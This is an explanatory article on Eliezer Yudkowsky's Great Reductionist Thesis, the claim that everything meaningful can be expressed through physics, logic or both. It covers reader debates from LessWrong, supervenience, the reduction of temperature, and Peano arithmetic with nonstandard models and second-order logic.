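# The Great Reductionist Thesis: Can Everything We Value Be Expressed in Physics and Logic?

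## What does the Great Reductionist Thesis claim?

The Great Reductionist Thesis is the claim that people can eventually express everything meaningful by referring to the physical universe, to logic, or to both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, proposed it on 5 December 2012 in *Mixed Reference*, an essay on the group blog LessWrong. It is a form of reductionism, the view that facts of one kind consist entirely of facts of a more basic kind, as facts about heat consist entirely of facts about moving particles. Reductionists often apply this idea to a single subject, but Yudkowsky applied it to meaning in general, so the thesis covers arithmetic, causes, choices and moral judgments.

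Philosophers disagree about what the basic facts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, most contemporary reductionists take them to be physical, but reduction does not require this. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley denied that matter existed and reduced tables and chairs to collections of ideas. Yudkowsky takes physical facts as basic and adds logical ones, because "2 + 2 = 4" seems to be true without describing any physical object.

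*Mixed Reference* comes late in a series that Yudkowsky (2018) collected as *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*. The series begins with truth and causality, moves to mathematical logic and ends with sentences that need both. In its first post, *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), he presents it as groundwork for another series on open problems in "Friendly AI", meaning artificial intelligence with goals that are good for people. *Mixed Reference* opens with a challenge from Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Hogfather*, in which Death proposes grinding the universe to powder, sieving it and looking for "one atom of justice, one molecule of mercy." Nobody would find either, and the thesis is partly an attempt to explain how sentences about justice could still be true.

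### The thesis and the project

Yudkowsky starts from the idea of a truth-condition, which is what has to be the case for a sentence or belief to be true. *The Useful Idea of Truth* illustrates it with a test psychologists give young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and goes out, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. Her belief is a pattern of activity in her brain, and the marble is a plastic sphere. The belief is true if the marble is in the basket and false otherwise. This is a correspondence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* also applies that label to any other view on which truth consists in a relation to reality.

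A phrase can lack a truth-condition without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky imagines a literature professor who teaches that certain novelists are "post-utopian" and that students can recognize them by their "colonial alienation". The students pass the exam, but the two phrases may connect only to each other. In that case, no possible state of the world would make "Elaine is a post-utopian" true or false.

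Yudkowsky allows two things against which to compare a meaningful sentence, the actual universe and whatever follows from a set of axioms. The Great Reductionist Project is the work of spelling out such comparisons, concept by concept. The Great Reductionist Thesis is the prediction that this work can always succeed. *Mixed Reference* puts it as "everything meaningful can be expressed this way eventually." A person can pursue the project while doubting the thesis. Success with one concept supports the thesis without proving it, and a failed attempt does little to refute it because the thesis includes the word "eventually." Readers raised this difficulty in the comments and proposed several sharper versions of the thesis.

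Yudkowsky required that both the physical part and the logical part have an effective description, one that a computer could in principle work with. He did not develop the point, but without this condition, "whatever arrangement of particles makes the sentence true" would count as a reduction of any sentence.

### Physical reference

Physical reference is reference to something in the actual universe, fixed by causal links between it and the speaker. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Causal Reference* (2012), a person goes outdoors at various hours and sometimes feels brightness and warmth, sometimes darkness and cool. To explain the pattern, the person supposes a hidden cause with two states, 1 and 0, and names it "Sun". This thought is about the sun, and not, say, an anteater in Venezuela, because of its causal history rather than anything inside the person's head. Tracing the bright and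 warm sensations back to their source leads to the sun. Probabilities then determine which state each number stands for. For example, if a visible sun has a 95 percent chance of producing the bright sensation, "Sun = 1" means that the sun is visible.

The links can also run forward from a cause to effects that nobody will ever see. Suppose a spaceship crosses the cosmological horizon, the distance beyond which the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from coming back. No later observation can show whether the ship still exists. Yudkowsky counts "the ship still exists" as meaningful and true, because people saw the ship before it left and have good evidence for a general law that matter does not vanish. His view therefore differs from verificationism, the older doctrine that a sentence is meaningful only if its truth would make a difference to someone's experience.

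The thesis excludes some sentences that sound sensible. Suppose the universe is a computer simulation, and whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, the program sets one variable to its first possible value and another to its second. Neither variable affects anything else. If he wonders whether some variable "gets set to 1" when he sneezes, no causal link connects his thought to one variable rather than the other, or his "1" to either value. The sentence feels meaningful to him, but nothing determines what would make it true.

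### Logical reference

Numbers have no location and cause nothing, so no causal trail leads to them. We refer to them by logical reference, which is reference to what follows from premises or to a structure that axioms single out. Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* (2012) explains this through a dialogue with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers. The speaker begins by saying that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, the next one along. The logician suggests a structure that fits this description but has only two numbers, each the successor of the other, so that the count runs 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The speaker has to add that 0 is not the successor of any number. When the logician finds another loop, the speaker has to add that two numbers with the same successor are the same number.

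Each axiom excludes structures that the speaker did not mean. When a single structure remains, "2 + 2 = 4" is a statement about that structure, and no fact about apples could make it false. (Excluding the last unwanted candidates takes a stronger form of logic, which brings disputes of its own.)

Yudkowsky treats it as a physical fact that apples follow arithmetic. If you put two apples in a bowl and add two more, the bowl holds four, provided none appears or disappears in the meantime. Two clouds that collide form one larger cloud, so clouds do not behave like whole numbers. If part of the world behaves as the axioms of arithmetic require, every theorem about numbers holds for it too.

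### Two piles of apples

Mixed reference combines physical and logical reference by applying a logically defined function to a physical state. In the central example of *Mixed Reference*, a table holds one pile of two apples and another of three, and someone says that the product of the two numbers is six.

The remark begins with physical reference. Light from the table reaches the speaker's eyes, and tracing the cause of that experience leads to the particular lump of matter under discussion. That matter consists of particles, none of which has any appleness about it, so the next step is to sort. Some arrangements of particles count as "apples on the table", others as "a kitten on the table", and a great many different arrangements fall under each description. With the apples identified, the speaker counts them, going from one to the next and never counting the same apple twice. Call the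 physical state of the table s, and the results of the two counts a(s) and b(s). The last step multiplies them:

f(s) = a(s) × b(s) = 2 × 3 = 6

The sentence "the product is six" is true exactly when f(s) = 6. The axioms of arithmetic define multiplication, so a speaker who gets five has made a mistake, not just used a personal version of multiplication.

Neither physics nor mathematics alone supplies the six. The table holds five apples, and no physical law or object has a six in it. Mathematics is not enough because removing an apple can make the sentence about the apples false. Taking one from the smaller pile leaves a product of three, and taking one from the larger pile leaves four, but 2 × 3 = 6 remains true in both cases. The sentence also carries information about the table. Only four ways of filling two piles with whole apples give a product of six: one and six, two and three, three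 and two, and six and one. Someone who learns that the product is six can rule out every possible world in which the piles hold anything else, whereas learning that 2 × 3 = 6 rules out none.

Yudkowsky calls this "running a logical function over the physical universe", and he means it as the pattern for justice, mercy and fairness. A moral word would stand for a function, far more complicated than multiplication, that takes a physical situation as its input. The apple example shows that a sentence of this form can be true, objective and informative even though no part of the world corresponds to its last word. It is less helpful for working out which function a moral word stands for, because everyone who has learned arithmetic agrees on multiplication, while agreement about justice is much harder to find.

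### Wings and quarks

The sorting step in the apple example assumes that a sentence can be true of things that do not appear in fundamental physics. Yudkowsky had defended this four years earlier in *Reductionism* (2008), using a Boeing 747. Physicists apply the same fundamental theory to an airliner and to gold nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator, but engineers model the airliner quite differently. A computer model of its aerodynamics may have no element that stands for a quark, one of the elementary particles inside atomic nuclei, even though the plane contains quarks. In principle, someone could also model the plane using only elementary particles and forces, with no element that stands for a wing. This model would take absurdly long to run, but it would contain the facts about the wings implicitly, and a person who studied its output could work out where the wings were.

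On this view, the levels, from quarks to wings to airliners, belong to people's descriptions, and the world itself has only the bottom one. One reader replied that nobody has ever run a particle-level model of a 747, so Yudkowsky's further claim that such a model would predict better than the engineers' model is an extrapolation. That is fair, but "this 747 has wings" does not depend on that claim. A more fundamental objection is that if levels exist only in descriptions, and descriptions exist in minds, then minds must exist, and a mind is itself a high-level thing.

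Yudkowsky's *Reductive Reference* (2008), published a few weeks later, suggests an answer: "Implicit existence is not the same as nonexistence." There are no fundamental hands in physics, he writes, but a person who lost both would notice. Minds could exist in the same implicit way. He admits that every concept in this account, including belief, then rests on a physical basis that nobody can fully specify. He calls a word such as "snow" a "promissory note". People can tell snow from other things well enough to make good predictions, and they trust that some fairly simple boundary among arrangements of particles explains the difference, even if they misjudge a few cases such as plastic snow.

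### Why a utility function needs the reduction

A vague boundary around "snow" does little harm in ordinary talk, but vagueness matters more when a word describes what someone wants. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number representing how much an agent (anyone or anything that chooses between actions) prefers it. In one common view, which *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes and rejects, the outcomes are complete physical configurations of the universe. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* acknowledges that humans do not have utility functions in the strict sense, since experiments show that their preferences are inconsistent. For people, the term describes an idealized version of what they value.

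An agent also needs an ontology, the list of basic things and properties from which it builds its model of the world. As de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a designer may define the utility function over the items on that list. Take an agent that cares only about happiness. Its utility function has two stages:

U(s) = V(h(s))

Here h takes a state of the universe, s, and returns the amount of happiness in it, and V turns that amount into a number. If the ontology already includes people and how happy they are, h only has to add up their happiness. If it includes only particles, h has to sort the possible arrangements of particles by how much happiness they contain, and nobody knows how to write that function. The same problem arises for an agent that prefers beautiful worlds to ugly ones.

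If the thesis is true and "happiness" is meaningful, then some function h exists that a computer could in principle work with, though the thesis gives no method for finding it. If happiness were instead a third kind of fact, neither physical nor logical nor a mixture of the two, two universes with identical particles might contain different amounts of happiness, and no function of the particles alone could distinguish them.

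### How much remains to be done

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky says of reduction, "It is nowhere written that it is easy." He cites the word "cause", which people could explain only by gesturing until researchers invented formal causal models. He also considered the project unfinished, and listed several subjects that still seemed to need a third ingredient besides physics and logic, including conscious experience, the probabilities in quantum mechanics, and what to expect when there are several copies of oneself.

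When a reader asked why there should be exactly two kinds of thing, he replied that physics and logic are both "crisp" and that no proposed third kind is. He also thought one of the two might someday reduce to the other. Asked how confident he was, he gave the project around a 50 percent chance of working as he had described it, counting a reduction to a single kind as a success and an irreducible "degree of realness" as a failure.

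## How strong is the claim, and what would refute it?

In the comments on *Mixed Reference*, two readers, RobbBB and Esar, disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by "everything meaningful". RobbBB took the thesis to be that every true statement can be expressed in physical and logical terms. Esar read the phrase literally, so that the thesis also covers meaningful false statements. A meaningful falsehood that nobody can translate into physics and logic would therefore refute the thesis on Esar's reading but not on RobbBB's.

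Yudkowsky's wording favors Esar. RobbBB appealed instead to the way Yudkowsky argues. Yudkowsky takes sentences that look true but seem to need some extra ingredient, such as "the product is six", and explains how to do without it. He does not argue that sentences are nonsense because they can't be explained this way. When Esar wrote to ask him, Yudkowsky answered that the thesis covered "everything true and most meaningful false statements", which suggests a few exceptions. Esar then asked whether some meaningful falsehoods fell outside it. Yudkowsky replied "Nope" and added a garbled sentence, which he later attributed to a typo.

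### Esar's argument

Esar then argued that the truth version implies the meaning version, so that RobbBB could not hold one without the other. The argument has four steps:

1. Every true statement has an expression in physics and logic.
2. The negation of any false statement is true.
3. If a statement has such an expression, so does its negation.
4. Therefore every false statement has such an expression.

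Suppose someone sees the piles of two and three apples and says that their product is seven. This is false, so "the product is not seven" is true and, by step 1, can be expressed in physics and logic. Putting "it is not the case that" in front of that expression then expresses the original false claim. Step 3 is hard to reject, because "not" is a logical word and the thesis allows logic.

RobbBB accepted the argument. But he could not accept the meaning version because of sentences like "there are no ghosts", so he gave up the truth version as well.

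### Ghosts and the fact that nothing else exists

"There are no ghosts" seems to be true, so by Esar's argument the truth version requires a physical and logical expression for "there are ghosts". This is awkward if being non-physical is part of what "ghost" means. A speaker with only physical and logical words could still say that something exists that is not a particle, a field, or anything else physicists recognize. But "there are gods" would get much the same translation, even though it means something different.

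RobbBB therefore proposed a derivation version, in which every truth can be deduced from the physical truths, the logical truths, and statements of what the remaining words mean. For the word "ghost", this requires only that someone who knew all the physical facts and what "ghost" means could work out that there are no ghosts, without having to translate the word into physics.

This deduction needs one more premise. A list of everything physical does not rule out ghosts, just as a list of the apples in a kitchen does not rule out a pear. The list has to end with "and that is all there is", which RobbBB called a totality fact. In a toy universe of particles and points of spacetime, it would be

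∀x (P(x) ∨ C(x))

or in words, everything is either a particle or a point of spacetime. If a ghost is by definition neither, it follows that there are no ghosts. Ordinary descriptions need such facts too. If you say that matter fills every point of a two-inch cube, you have described an object at least that big, and you still have to say that it stops there.

Esar objected that nobody could deduce the totality fact from the other facts. RobbBB agreed but counted it among the physical truths. People believe it on evidence, because physical categories have so far been enough to account for what they observe. The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar allowance in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). He thought it fair to call "an electron responds only to these forces" a physical condition, because physicists investigate that kind of question.

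Yudkowsky was unhappy with this solution. He asked what it could mean for a ghost to exist and be non-physical. He also worried that RobbBB, by rejecting the truth version, had inferred from facts about language that irreducible things exist, a discovery that should require something like a particle accelerator. RobbBB answered that he was much more confident that everything is physical than that his opponents were talking nonsense, and he did not want the first belief to depend on the second. That seems right, since people can have good evidence that there are no ghosts without a theory of meaning.

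### Supervenience is weaker than definition

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between defining a concept in physical terms and showing that it supervenes on physical facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* quotes Lewis's account of supervenience: "there could be no difference of one sort without differences of another". His example is a picture made of a million pixels, each light or dark. The picture cannot change unless some pixel changes. Lewis concludes that the picture is nothing over and above the pixels, and that supervenience of this kind is reduction.

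But supervenience does not guarantee a usable definition. A two-by-two grid of black-and-white pixels can show 2⁴ = 16 pictures. Each property of these pictures corresponds to the set of pictures that have it. Being the same on the left and the right, for example, is true of four of them. There are therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 properties, and someone could define each by listing its pictures. With a million pixels, the number of properties is 2^(2^1,000,000). All of them supervene on the pixels, but hardly any have a description short enough for anyone to write down.

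If the universe has infinitely many possible states, the gap is wider still. Every computer program is a finite string of symbols, so all possible programs fit in a single infinite list, but an infinite set of states has too many properties to list this way. Most properties that supervene on physics therefore lack the effective description that Yudkowsky required. The function h from the previous section gives the amount of happiness in a state of the universe. If happiness supervenes on physics, h exists, but that does not mean a computer could calculate it.

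Lewis argues that most features that supervene on physics are too complicated for anyone to detect, name or think about. But people are finite collections of particles, and they do detect pain and anger in one another, so these features must have some kind of simplicity, perhaps one that is hard to see. He compares them to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that comes from a very short formula. This is a good argument for the thesis when applied to words that people use consistently. It is weaker for words like "justice", where people disagree about so many cases that they may not all be tracking the same thing.

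Supervenience also fails to settle which facts are more basic. If tables reduce to particles, then particles do not reduce to tables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, the logic of supervenience does not guarantee this asymmetry, and in some cases of reduction the supervenience runs both ways. For example, when a row of pixels spells out a number in binary, neither the pixels nor the number can change without the other changing, but the row spells that number because of its pixels, not the reverse.

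### What Lewis thought we could know in advance

Lewis described his position as "an a priori reductionism about everything", meaning he thought he could know it without observation. It doesn't include the claim that everything is physical, though it sounds stronger than Yudkowsky's thesis. Lewis held a priori that every contingent truth (one that could have been false) is true because of some pattern of fundamental properties and relations. He considered it an empirical question whether those properties are all physical, like mass and charge. He believed they are, because physics has been so successful. The discovery of irreducible spirits would refute his materialism but not his general reductionism.

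Yudkowsky's thesis combines both claims, so a critic can attack either one. Few critics reject all of it. David Chalmers is one of the best-known opponents of a physical account of experience, but in *The Conscious Mind* he argues that almost everything else follows from the physical facts.

### Temperature

Temperature is a standard example of a successful scientific reduction. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of how such reductions work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his account, one theory reduces to another when scientists can derive the first theory's laws from the second, usually using "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies.

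Start with a gas of N molecules in a container of volume V. Newton's laws, applied to molecules bouncing off the walls, give a formula for the pressure p:

pV = (2/3) × N × Ē

Here Ē is the average energy of a molecule's motion. The formula does not mention temperature, so the derivation needs a bridge law:

Ē = (3/2) × kT

T is the temperature, and k is a constant that converts degrees into units of energy. Substituting the second formula into the first gives pV = NkT, the ideal gas law, which earlier scientists had found by measuring gases.

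Nagel allowed bridge laws that state what words mean, that are conventions, or that are empirical discoveries. RobbBB's derivation version allows only those that state what words mean, because an extra empirical law linking the physical facts to something else might itself be a third kind of fact. The gas example seems to be a problem for his version, since nobody could have discovered molecules by thinking about the word "temperature". Lewis considers a similar worry about boiling. It took research to find out what boiling is in terms of fundamental physics, but no one concludes that boiling is irreducible. A defender of the derivation version can say that "temperature" means whatever plays a certain role, such as making thermometers rise and heat flow from hot things to cold ones. Physicists then discovered what plays that role in a gas.

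Something other than moving molecules plays the role of temperature in radiation. If you pump all the air out of a hot oven, the radiation inside still has a temperature, though there are no molecules left to move. The energy of radiation also rises faster with temperature. Doubling the temperature of a simple gas doubles its energy, while doubling the temperature of radiation in a box of fixed size multiplies its energy by sixteen. So "temperature is the average energy of moving molecules" holds for gases but not in general.

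Different physical states can realize the same higher-level property, which philosophers call multiple realizability. In the 1960s and 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this idea to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. If a human and an octopus can both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems, pain cannot be identical to one particular state of the human brain.

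Lewis replies that the identities can hold within a kind. Pain in humans might be one physical state and pain in Martians another, just as temperature is one thing in a gas and another in radiation. He also warns against exaggerating the differences. Two calculators might differ only in a switch that determines whether a carried digit goes into register A or register B. We could say that the carrying is done by different states in the two machines, or that in both it is done by a state of whichever register the switch selects.

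Physicists found a general description of this sort for temperature. Let W be the number of microscopic arrangements that a system could have at energy E. Its entropy is S = k × ln W, and its temperature comes from how fast the entropy rises as energy is added:

1/T = dS/dE

For a simple gas, W is proportional to E^(3N/2). This gives 1/T = 3Nk/(2E), which is the bridge law for gases again, since E/N is the average energy Ē. For radiation, S is proportional to E^(3/4), so E is proportional to T⁴, and doubling T gives the factor of sixteen. The definition is a case of mixed reference because it applies counting and calculus to a physical system.

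Multiple realizability therefore does little to weaken Yudkowsky's thesis. He allowed many arrangements of particles to count as "apples on the table" and never required one physical state for each word. Multiple realizability would be a problem for the thesis only if the states that realize some property had nothing in common that a finite rule could capture.

### Does the thesis refute itself?

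Yudkowsky's thesis resembles a program that the logical empiricists pursued in the 1920s and 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of them, Rudolf Carnap, claiming in 1934 that "all empirical statements can be expressed in a single language". Carnap meant a language of observation, and he and his colleague Otto Neurath thought of reduction as translation into it. Yudkowsky instead takes the physical world itself as basic.

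The logical empiricists' verification principle exempted statements that logic alone makes true or false. Critics objected that the principle itself is not a truth of logic and no observation seems to test it, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Some of its defenders replied that it was a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". This avoids the contradiction but leaves anyone free to reject the proposal.

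A commenter on *Mixed Reference* raised the same problem for the thesis, calling the phrase "everything meaningful" "dangerously self-referential". If the thesis cannot be expressed in physics and logic, it is meaningless by its own standard. Esar argued that a statement mixing physics and logic rules out some possible worlds, as "the product is six" rules out most arrangements of apples. But a claim about which sentences have meaning does not seem to rule out any world, nor does it seem to be a truth of logic.

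RobbBB answered that the thesis does rule out some worlds. There could have been a world with truths that no language can express, or with expressible truths that are neither physical nor logical, so it is an empirical claim that our world is not like that. This answer works well for the truth version of the thesis, but less well for the meaning version, which covers all meaningful sentences, whatever the world is like.

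### Yudkowsky's three questions

Yudkowsky responded to the debate by separating the questions of what can be real, what an AI should be able to represent, and what people can argue about in English.

He guessed that only universes with an orderly structure of causes and effects can be real. But he might be wrong, so he wanted an AI to be able to represent a universe with time travel. He set a demanding standard for representation. An AI that rewrites itself would have to be able to build a successor with a similar representation and keep track of what that representation corresponds to. The unobservable variable that changes when he sneezes fails this test.

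People can argue about whether God could make a rock too heavy for him to lift and then lift it. Yudkowsky was willing to have such conversations, partly because a speaker might turn out to mean something. But he thought that nothing about reality follows from people being able to say a sentence and feel that they understand it.

He then said that the thesis is about what is real, which brings him close to RobbBB's truth version. If "There are no ghosts" means non-physical ghosts, people can argue about it, and it is true in a loose sense. But in his strict sense it has no truth-condition, so it is not a truth that needs translating. This protects the thesis from the ghost example, but it also means that someone who thinks believers in non-physical ghosts are simply mistaken can no longer say so in the strict sense.

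Yudkowsky also answered the charge that the thesis refutes itself. He suggested that a finished theory of representation would mathematically describe a class of possible universes and the representations that fit them. That description would be pure logic. The thesis would add the physical claim that the actual universe belongs to this class, which would make it an ordinary case of mixed reference. The verification principle can't be defended in a similar way. But nobody has produced the finished theory, so Yudkowsky has shown only how the thesis might turn out to be expressible in its own terms.

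### What could count against it

Another reader asked what would count as evidence for or against the thesis before the project is finished. One answer was that after about 300 successes, we should be very confident that the next case will succeed, but much less confident that every case up to the thousandth will. We can calculate both chances using a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If we start with no idea how often reduction succeeds and then see 300 successes in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 301/302, or 99.7 percent. The chance that the next 700 all succeed is 301/1001, or about 30 percent.

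Somebody complained that this was cheating, because reductionists reclassify every failure as a case they have not yet worked out. If no attempt can count as a failure, a run of 300 successes means very little. David Gentile's letter *Physics reductionism and the real world* (2006) has the same problem. The physicist George Ellis had called the claim that everything reduces to physics an "unprovable philosophical supposition". Gentile replied that "reductionism always works" is open to refutation and has passed every test so far. He is right that it could in principle be false, but a test needs a result that would count as failing, and an unsuccessful attempt at reduction does not provide one.

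The thesis is hard to refute because it is a claim that some suitable expression exists for every truth. Failing to find an expression does not show that there is none. A critic would have to prove that none is possible, for instance by showing that two worlds could agree in every physical and logical fact and still differ in some other way. The best-known attempts concern conscious experience.

Yudkowsky admitted that the thesis would be hard to refute, because almost anything he could imagine a computer-based AI referring to would have a formal description, and so would confirm the thesis if it turned out to be real. But he denied that the thesis was empty, and gave an example of what would refute it. In the example, people have a sense that lets them know God directly. No computation can reproduce this sense and no axioms can describe it, but baptizing an AI gives it the same sense. If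 all this were so, "some things are inherently mysterious" would be true, and the thesis would be false.

RobbBB offered other candidates, including properties that no language can express, true contradictions, and things that are fundamentally vague. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that these would refute him, but added that if RobbBB described such a universe precisely, the description would probably fit within physics and logic. An irreducible soul, for example, would refute the thesis only until someone explained how it works and why brain damage affects it, because the explanation would give it a mechanism. This comes close to conceding the complaint about reclassified failures, since a counterexample has to be precise to count, and making it precise would probably bring it within physics and logic.

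He was more open to practical evidence. If magic or prayer worked, he said, it would strongly suggest that his whole framework was wrong. More generally, he should reconsider if someone derived predictions from a claim he considered meaningless and they came true. That is a fair test, though it would not show which part of the framework to give up.

### What counts as physical?

The word "physical" raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Carl Hempel made famous. If it means what present-day physics describes, the thesis is probably false, because physicists expect to revise and extend their theories. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what the thesis means, since a finished physics might even include souls.

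Lewis's version of materialism suggests a middle course. He hoped that future physicists would complete the list of fundamental properties "in the same distinctive style". Any properties still to be discovered would belong to very small things that come in large classes of exact duplicates. The same properties and laws would apply to living and dead matter, and to things with and without feelings. This definition leaves room for new particles but excludes a fundamental property that occurs only in brains, so materialism would be false if such a property existed.

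RobbBB suggested defining "physical" by what it excludes, such as mental facts that nobody can express in non-mental terms. To show why the definition matters, he imagined a world with fundamental laws of magic that respond to the sounds of Latin. A programmer could write those laws down and an AI could model them, so everything in that world would be expressible, but the world would be very far from anything scientists call physical. The claim that everything is expressible is therefore independent of the claim that everything is physical. Yudkowsky doubted that spoken sounds could be fundamental, because they already consist of simpler patterns. But he agreed that the failure of either claim would more or less refute the thesis, as long as "physical" could include exotic laws such as those of time travel.

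For someone trying to write a utility function, whether what we value can be expressed matters much more than whether the basic ingredients of the description count as "physical."

### Why two kinds, and at what odds?

Yudkowsky stops at two kinds of fact because of the crispness of physics and logic, which is an argument from experience. He had not proved that two are enough, and several readers noticed. One wrote that Yudkowsky could have called the essay "Experiences: the Third Kind of Stuff" without contradicting anything he had argued earlier in the series. Another defended him by treating "no more than two" as a hypothesis to test case by case.

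The argument has some force, because adding a new kind of fact whenever a concept is puzzling explains very little. But people took centuries to make logic and physics precise, and a third kind of fact might look vague only because nobody has yet done the same work on it. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have better luck making this third kind precise than reducing it to the other two.

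Yudkowsky's 50 percent was for the project as a whole, and he was far more confident about individual cases. He gave reduction a 95 percent chance of being right "on the next occasion" for the puzzles about copies of people and degrees of reality, and over 99 percent for subjects that confused him less. He offered no odds on free will because he could not think of a judge who did not already consider the matter settled. The 50 percent is compatible with the higher figures, because 69 independent reductions, each with a 99 percent chance of success, would have about a 50 percent chance of all succeeding.

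RobbBB used Yudkowsky's 50 percent figure to argue against the meaning version of the thesis. He argued that if denying the thesis were meaningless, the thesis would be true by definition, and Yudkowsky should have given it a probability close to 1.

The terms of the bet are also stricter than some of Yudkowsky's later remarks. He would lose the bet if physicists discovered an irreducible degree of reality, even though they could state the law governing it in an exact formula. In those later remarks, he treats nearly anything with a formal description as confirming the thesis, so the same discovery would seem to confirm it.

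## Can axioms fix what logical words refer to?

Words for physical things refer to them through causal links, but no such link connects a speaker to the number two. If the thesis is right, axioms alone must fix what "two" refers to, by describing a structure so exactly that no other structure fits. The whole numbers are a good test of whether axioms can do this, because people agree about arithmetic far more than about happiness or fairness.

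### Five axioms for counting

The usual axioms are named after Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician who published a version of them in 1889. "Number" here means 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the successor of a number is the next one.

| Axiom | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| 0 is a number. | A structure with nothing in it |
| Every number has exactly one successor, which is also a number. | A count that stops, such as 0, 1, 2 with nothing after 2 |
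| 0 is not the successor of any number. | A loop back to the start: 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
| If two numbers have the same successor, they are the same number. | A loop that starts later: 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, … |
| Induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. | Anything that counting from 0 never reaches |

Without induction, the axioms allow objects other than the familiar numbers. There could be a separate loop of three objects, A, B and C, each the successor of the one before, or a second chain with no beginning and no end: …, −2\*, −1\*, 0\*, 1\*, 2\*, …. Induction excludes both. Zero has the property of being reachable from 0 by counting, and so does the successor of anything that has it, so by induction every number has it. The objects in the loop and the second chain lack this property, so they are not numbers.

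In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky argues that people need axioms for the word "number" to be about numbers at all. He denies that these axioms are assumptions about something people could already discuss. The economist Steven Landsburg disagreed in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), a reply on his blog. He pointed out that mathematicians had no trouble talking about numbers for more than two thousand years before Peano, so the axioms are a simplified model of what they were already doing. He also thought Yudkowsky's imaginary logician, who understands logic but has never heard of numbers, was impossible, because anyone who understands proofs understands sequences of steps and so already knows a lot about numbers. One of his readers answered that a person can take steps in order without having the concept of a sequence.

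### Numbers that counting never reaches

Induction as stated above covers every property, so stating it requires second-order logic. First-order logic allows general claims about objects, such as "every number has a successor", but not about properties or collections of objects. In first-order logic, induction therefore becomes an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express.

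Yudkowsky's sequel, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, explains how this list excludes the loop, using induction on the property x ≠ x + 3. Zero has this property because 3 is a successor and 0 is not. If x has it, so does x + 1, because x + 1 = x + 4 would give x and x + 3 the same successor, making them equal. By induction, every number has the property. Three steps from A lead back to A, so A lacks the property and is not a number.

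No choice of first-order axioms would rule out the endless chain. The argument uses the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a list of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then the whole list is true in some structure.

1. Start with any list of first-order axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers.
2. Introduce a new name, c, and add the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2", and so on without end.
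3. Any finite part of this longer list mentions only finitely many numbers. If the largest is a million, let c be a million and one. Every sentence in that part is then true of the ordinary numbers.
4. By the compactness theorem, some structure makes the whole list true. It obeys all the original axioms and contains an object, c, that is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number.

The compactness theorem follows from the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. He showed that if no structure fits a list of first-order sentences, then the list implies a contradiction that can be derived from it. A derivation has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and no structure fits those sentences either.

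Logicians call c a nonstandard number. It has a successor and a predecessor, each of which has its own successor and predecessor, so c belongs to a chain that is endless in both directions. There must also be other chains. For example, c + c is larger than c + 1, c + 2 and everything else in c's chain, so it must lie in a later one.

These extra numbers affect claims about ordinary machines. A program could work through every possible proof from the first-order Peano axioms and stop if it found a contradiction. The axioms are consistent, so the program would run forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. By the completeness theorem, any sentence that can't be proved from the axioms is false in some structure that satisfies them. In that structure, the program stops after a nonstandard number of steps.

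### Second-order induction and its price

Second-order induction covers every collection of objects, whether or not a formula describes it. One of these collections contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number. Since c is not in this collection, c is not a number.

Only one kind of structure satisfies the five axioms. Given any two structures that satisfy them, we can match the zero of one with the zero of the other, then match their successors, and so on. Induction guarantees that this leaves nothing unmatched on either side. The two structures may consist of different objects, but they have the same arrangement, so logicians call them isomorphic.

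This does not contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what people can prove from axioms. The logician Jaakko Hintikka, whom *Gödel's Theorem* quotes, considered "descriptive completeness" more important. Axioms are descriptively complete when they capture the intended structure, as the second-order Peano axioms do.

The drawback of axioms that leave only one structure for arithmetic is that no computer program can list everything that follows from them. Suppose one could. Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false in that structure, so either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms. Logicians can write "this program eventually stops" as a sentence of arithmetic, so you could find out whether a program stops by waiting for this sentence or its negation to appear on the list. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for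 every program.

### Is the description still effective?

Yudkowsky required logical references to have an effective description, one that a computer could in principle work with. Landsburg argued that second-order logic is not logic, because logic is a mechanical way of drawing conclusions from the form of sentences, and no computer can check a second-order proof. If Landsburg is right, Yudkowsky is wrong to explain meaning by what follows from axioms, because in second-order logic people must grasp the meaning before they can tell what follows.

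His claim about computers goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) sets out explicit rules for second-order proofs. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published these rules in 1938, and a computer can check whether a proof follows them. The rules are enough to prove that certain programs always stop, even though this cannot be proved from the first-order Peano axioms. Turing's result excludes only a complete set of such rules.

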